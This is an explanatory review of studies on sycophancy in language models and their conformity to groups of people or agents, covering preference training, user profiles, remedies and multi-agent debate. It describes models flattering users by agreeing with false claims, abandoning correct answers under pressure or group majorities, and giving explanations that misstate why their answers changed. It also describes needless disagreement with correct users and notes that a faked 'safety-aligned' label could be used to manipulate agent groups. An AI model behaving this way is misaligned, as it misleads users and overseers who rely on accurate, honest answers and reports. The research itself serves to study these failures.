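Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these preferences weak and point out that they were often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, for example, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

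A weak preference can still have a large effect after training. Leaving out ties, people in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time. In the earlier example, training at strength 4 on a 60-to-40 preference raised agreement with a false claim from 20% to 56%. A 59-to-41 preference would raise it to about 51%, and Community Alignment's preference, about 52 to 48, would raise it only to 27%.

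This calculation assumes that people favour validation just as much when the user is wrong, but the results vary between collections. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The high figure for Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions, but the collections also differ in their topics, users and instructions.

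Models might also generalise from cases where agreement was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a collection full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. They did not test this by training a model on these collections.

The researchers did run a training experiment with AI judges. They searched for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. A language model then wrote a marking guide for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model with these guides and others with guides that favoured the opposite values.

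After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values and 37.9% for a model with a neutral guide. The 3-point difference is modest, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. But the gap had grown from 0.3 points after 10 steps and was still growing, so longer training might have widened it further.

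### A user profile before the question

Many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, most of them commercial. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular imaginary user, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message.

A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so adding text about a person was not enough to produce this increase. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message, agreement was only 2.4 points above the rate with no added context. Long conversations about a user's life raised agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points without any profile, even when they were about the wrong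 user.

Nobody trained or rated the models during this experiment, so part of a chatbot's sycophancy depends on the text its developer adds before the user's question. Training may still determine how strongly a model reacts to that text. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The users and their messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often real users encounter sycophancy.

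Even without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Most modern chatbots go through some form of preference training, so this wide range suggests that such training need not make a model sycophantic. How developers train and test their models probably matters more than whether they use preferences at all. Results from the small open models can't settle this, because their developers used different data and far fewer parameters.

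### Choosing a remedy

If sycophancy comes from raters, developers should change whose preferences they collect and how they balance them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using a more representative group of raters and checking that the data do not reward validation when correction is needed. Shapira and colleagues' penalty also acts at this stage, but even a perfect penalty would only have held Tülu 3's opinion scores at about 85%, their level after instruction tuning.

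To get below that level, developers would have to change the earlier data, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* recommends. They could add examples in which the model politely corrects a user. Deleting bad examples is unlikely to be enough when the cause is a difference between two teacher models. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 OLMo 3 pairs that seemed most closely linked to giving in, and it made little difference. They suggest taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, which developers can approximate by having a judge choose among answers from many models.

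Profiles need a different fix because they take effect after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could summarise the profile differently, or leave it out when a question calls for a factual correction. A user who asks whether a medicine is safe may still need the chatbot to remember her allergies, so the chatbot would have to include the relevant facts but not her opinions.

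Warmth is harder to give up, since developers want it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. Neither aim requires a model to endorse falsehoods, but the results give developers a reason to test friendly models with upset or mistaken users as well as with ordinary questions. The definition of failure in OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests will also affect what its models learn.

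### The risk of needless disagreement

A model could pass many sycophancy tests by never agreeing with anyone. It could pass Blank and colleagues' test just by repeating its first answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader labels strong challenges to valid claims as "inappropriate pushback", but their main measure counts only inappropriate agreement. Training a model only to lower that number could make it argue with people who are right.

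*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of sycophancy that leaves room for proper agreement. Under this definition, a response is sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves, the model moves towards it, and the response becomes less accurate or independent as a result. The test for the last condition is whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. By this test, comforting a grieving user is not sycophantic, and neither is changing an answer because the user has provided new evidence. The test can also identify needless disagreement, since an honest adviser would not dispute a correct claim just to seem independent.

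The figures in *Don't Blame The Preferences* show why tests should cover both kinds of mistake. In the pushback test, when a model's first answer was wrong, the user argued for the right one, and the researchers recorded how often the model accepted it.

| Model | Gave up a right answer, before preference training | Gave up a right answer, after | Accepted a correction, before preference training | Accepted a correction, after |
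|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% | 48.0% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% | 63.8% | 76.4% | 71.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% | 45.1% | 70.0% | 78.5% |

Tülu 3 improved on both measures, keeping more right answers and accepting more corrections. SmolLM3 became slightly less willing to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong, so a test of right answers alone would have overstated its progress. OLMo 3 gave up more right answers and accepted fewer corrections. Refusing a correction was sometimes reasonable, though, because some users backed the right answer with an invented expert or article that a careful model could doubt.

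## Whether language models yield to groups

In the pushback tests, a single user tells the model that it is wrong. Group conformity involves several other speakers, either people or AI systems, who have all given the same answer but haven't asked the model to agree. A model could resist a user's pushback and still follow a majority, or the reverse.

Conformity to a group is hard to separate completely from sycophancy toward the user. In most group experiments, the other speakers are invented, and their answers are listed in the user's message. A model might treat six identical answers as a hint about what the user believes, and following them would then be a kind of sycophancy.

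### Asch's experiment as a written conversation

Nearly everyone in Asch's experiments could see which line was right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, made sure each model also knew the right answers by first asking it factual questions alone and keeping only those it answered correctly. They then repeated each question in a conversation where the model spoke last, after up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer. All the models they tested, which were small and open, conformed to some degree, and they conformed more as the number of participants grew. When the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers instead, adding more of them hardly affected accuracy in the one model checked, so the conversational format did not cause the conformity.

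The models had started out less confident on the questions where they later yielded. One of them, Llama 3, also tended to yield more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. This could partly reflect lucky guesses. If a model knows 20% of the answers in a subject and guesses the rest from four options, it will get about 40% right, half of them by luck. Dropping a guess because six others disagree is sensible, but in the experiment it counts as yielding on a question the model could answer.

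Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on 3,299 reasoning questions, with six other agents answering first. When all six gave the same wrong answer, GPT-4o missed 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. That share rose to 37.9% when the agents had been right in earlier rounds.

In another version, the agents were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last one. GPT-4o then missed 26.6% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and the smallest Llama 3.1 model missed 91.2%. Weng and colleagues count these errors as conformity too, but they are closer to anticonformity, because the models rejected the group's correct answer. A model that merely distrusted the group would have kept its own correct answer.

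### How current models respond

Those models are now old. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences 100 times to see which words it favoured. Next, they offered it pairs of words, along with two poor alternatives, and recorded how often it chose each. Finally, they repeated the question after listing the answers of one, two, five or ten other participants, who all chose the word in the pair that the model had picked less often.

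| Word paired with the model's favourite | Average shift towards the choice of ten others |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a partly similar meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

All six models conformed. When both words were common in the model's own writing, the shift with ten other participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. One other participant produced an average shift of 22 points. The effect grew until there were five other participants and then changed little. Asch similarly found that increasing the majority beyond three people added little to conformity.

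The models may have treated implausible suggestions the same way as plausible ones, despite the zero in the last row. If hearing from the group always multiplied the odds of choosing its word by ten, a word the model would choose 30% of the time alone would rise to 81%, but a word it would choose 0.1% of the time would rise only to about 1%. The same influence can therefore have a large or negligible effect, depending on how likely the model already was to choose the word.

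The experiment used only ten sentences. It shows that current models follow groups when choosing between two reasonable words, but not how often they would give up a fact they know.

A lone ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants, but the results for models conflict. Zhu and colleagues found that one participant who gave a different wrong answer made models yield less, especially the models that had yielded most. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, a single dissenter among the six agents raised a large Qwen model's error rate from about 30% to 40%.

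### Who the other speakers are

The effect of an ally may depend on which group the ally belongs to. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models nine tasks, including a written version of Asch's line test. Seven other participants gave the same wrong answer. The researchers told the model its group and labelled the others as members of the same group or a different one. The groups were either two colours, AI systems and humans, or two families of AI models. In some versions, an ally gave the right answer.

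| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the model's group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| From the other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

Without group labels, models switched to the majority's wrong answer 13.3% of the time. An ally from the same group as the majority made no clear difference, while an ally from the opposite group strengthened whatever effect the majority's label had. Group membership had a much larger effect in a human experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, where conformity was 58% to a person's own group and 8% to another group.

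The colours had the largest effect, even though they meant nothing. Models followed a majority of the other colour 4.2% of the time. They followed a majority of humans 11.8% of the time, which was not clearly below the rate without labels. Asking models to reason step by step before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership.

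Studies disagree about whether models trust people or machines more. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that four models followed answers labelled as coming from human experts more than answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy but relied on an algorithm more often when they had to choose.

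A group's claimed credentials also affect conformity. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, conformity rose to 19.6% when the wrong majority was described as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when it was described as not safety-aligned. Such a label is easy to fake, so anyone who can add messages to a group of AI agents could exploit it.

### When several models discuss a question

Developers sometimes have several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, in the hope of catching mistakes. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested this with groups of three copies of the same small model. For comparison, the same models also reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers.

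For two of the three models tested, discussion among three copies of the model was about one percentage point more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. The gain for the third model was smaller and could have been chance. Discussion also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer more often than when each reconsidered separately, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Someone who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability could therefore be worse off after a discussion, even if it slightly improved accuracy.

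Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent opinions each group was worth. One common formula for this is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two of them being right. Three voters with a correlation of 0.25 are worth two independent ones, but at 0.9 they are worth only 1.07. Over repeated rounds of discussion, the three copies approached the value of a single opinion, whereas copies that reconsidered separately stayed more independent.

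Many of the models had settled on a new answer before writing any argument for it. When the researchers stopped one model, Qwen3.5-9B, just after it had read the others' messages, its answer already matched its eventual choice in 65% of the cases where it was going to change, compared with 22% when it changed its answer without reading anyone else's. The reasoning it then wrote often justified a choice it had already made.

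Other studies find that discussion helps little or does some harm. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues in which discussion was no more accurate than independent answering when both used the same method of combining answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that accuracy could fall from round to round even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In one set-up in *SLMJury* (2026), discussion lowered accuracy only from 87.81% to 87.04%, but when the models disagreed at first, the others talked a correct model out of its answer 35 to 40% of the time.

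These losses would matter less if models were as good at correcting each other as they are at misleading each other. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested this by showing four small models the answers of six simulated peers.

| Peers' answers | Right answers the model made wrong | Wrong answers the model made right |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| All wrong | 62.9% | |
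| All right | | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct, because wrong peers added 47 points to the first column and right peers added only 19 to the second. But in the mixed group, three peers already gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so making everyone wrong reversed the group's advice, while making everyone right only strengthened it. The gap between 62.9% and 51.5% is a better measure of the difference, though part of it may exist because questions a model gets wrong alone tend to be harder.

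### Evidence, approval or copied text

A model could follow a group because it uses the group's answers as evidence, which would be informational influence. It could also behave as people do under normative influence, or simply repeat an answer that appears many times in its prompt. These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one factor at a time.

| Change | Answers used as evidence | Behaviour like seeking approval | Copying of repeated text |
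|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers become better informed | More conformity | Little change | Little change |
| The model's answer becomes public | Little change | More conformity | Little change |
| One summary replaces the repeated answers | Little change | Little change | Less conformity |

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, made the first two changes. They asked six models to vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room, and told each model which fruit it preferred and that the other participants preferred the other one. Four models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to a public ballot alone, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five models also conformed more when the other participants had seen the room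 and noted its colours and lighting, so most of the models responded to both kinds of influence.

No review would take place, however, and the models' answers had no consequences for them. They may have been continuing a familiar story in which employees agree with their colleagues when someone is watching. Bito and colleagues also found that publicity and better-informed speakers changed one model's internal activity in different ways, especially in its early layers. But the prompts for the two conditions contained different sentences, which could have caused much of the difference.

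*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) compared public and private answers in simulated groups of 20 agents, 16 of which were instructed to oppose a rule privately. In the group discussion, 64% to 94% of these opponents, depending on the model, made supportive or neutral statements. The prompt had told them to fit in and implied that most others approved, but when YS removed both, the range was still 52% to 92%. YS concludes that the conversation itself produced the conformity. But the prompt still called the agent's opinion its "private belief", which may have suggested keeping it private. The study also counts neutral remarks as conformity, so its figures don't distinguish withholding an opinion from falsely agreeing.

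The best evidence for copying comes from Zhu and colleagues, who replaced the list of identical answers with a short statement that everyone had chosen the same option. Models conformed less, though the statement contained the same information. Models trained only to predict text also conformed more than their instruction-tuned versions, so training on human approval isn't necessary for this behaviour.

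Copying can't be the whole explanation. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, changing only the group labels changed how often models repeated the same wrong answer. Batra and colleagues found that identical text influenced a model differently when they attributed it to the model itself instead of to another agent. All three of their models also gave more weight to a speaker's stated accuracy record than to professional status, as they should if they treat answers as evidence. But Qu and colleagues found that models were slightly less confident after switching to a unanimous group's answer than after changing their answer in a mixed group. Unanimous agreement is stronger evidence, so it should have made them more confident.

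The models' own explanations don't establish why their answers changed. When Weng and colleagues asked about answers that had changed to match or oppose the group, Llama 3's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2's did so in only 7 of 260. Qwen2's answers had changed too, so its denials are poor evidence of what caused the changes.

A better experiment would make all three changes in the table, separately and together, on questions where the model had formed its own answer instead of receiving one in the prompt. After the public answer, the researcher could ask for a private one in the same conversation. If the model returned to its original answer, its agreement would look like public compliance. If it kept the group's answer, it could have privately accepted that answer or still be copying it, so the researcher would also need to remove the repeated answers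 before asking again.
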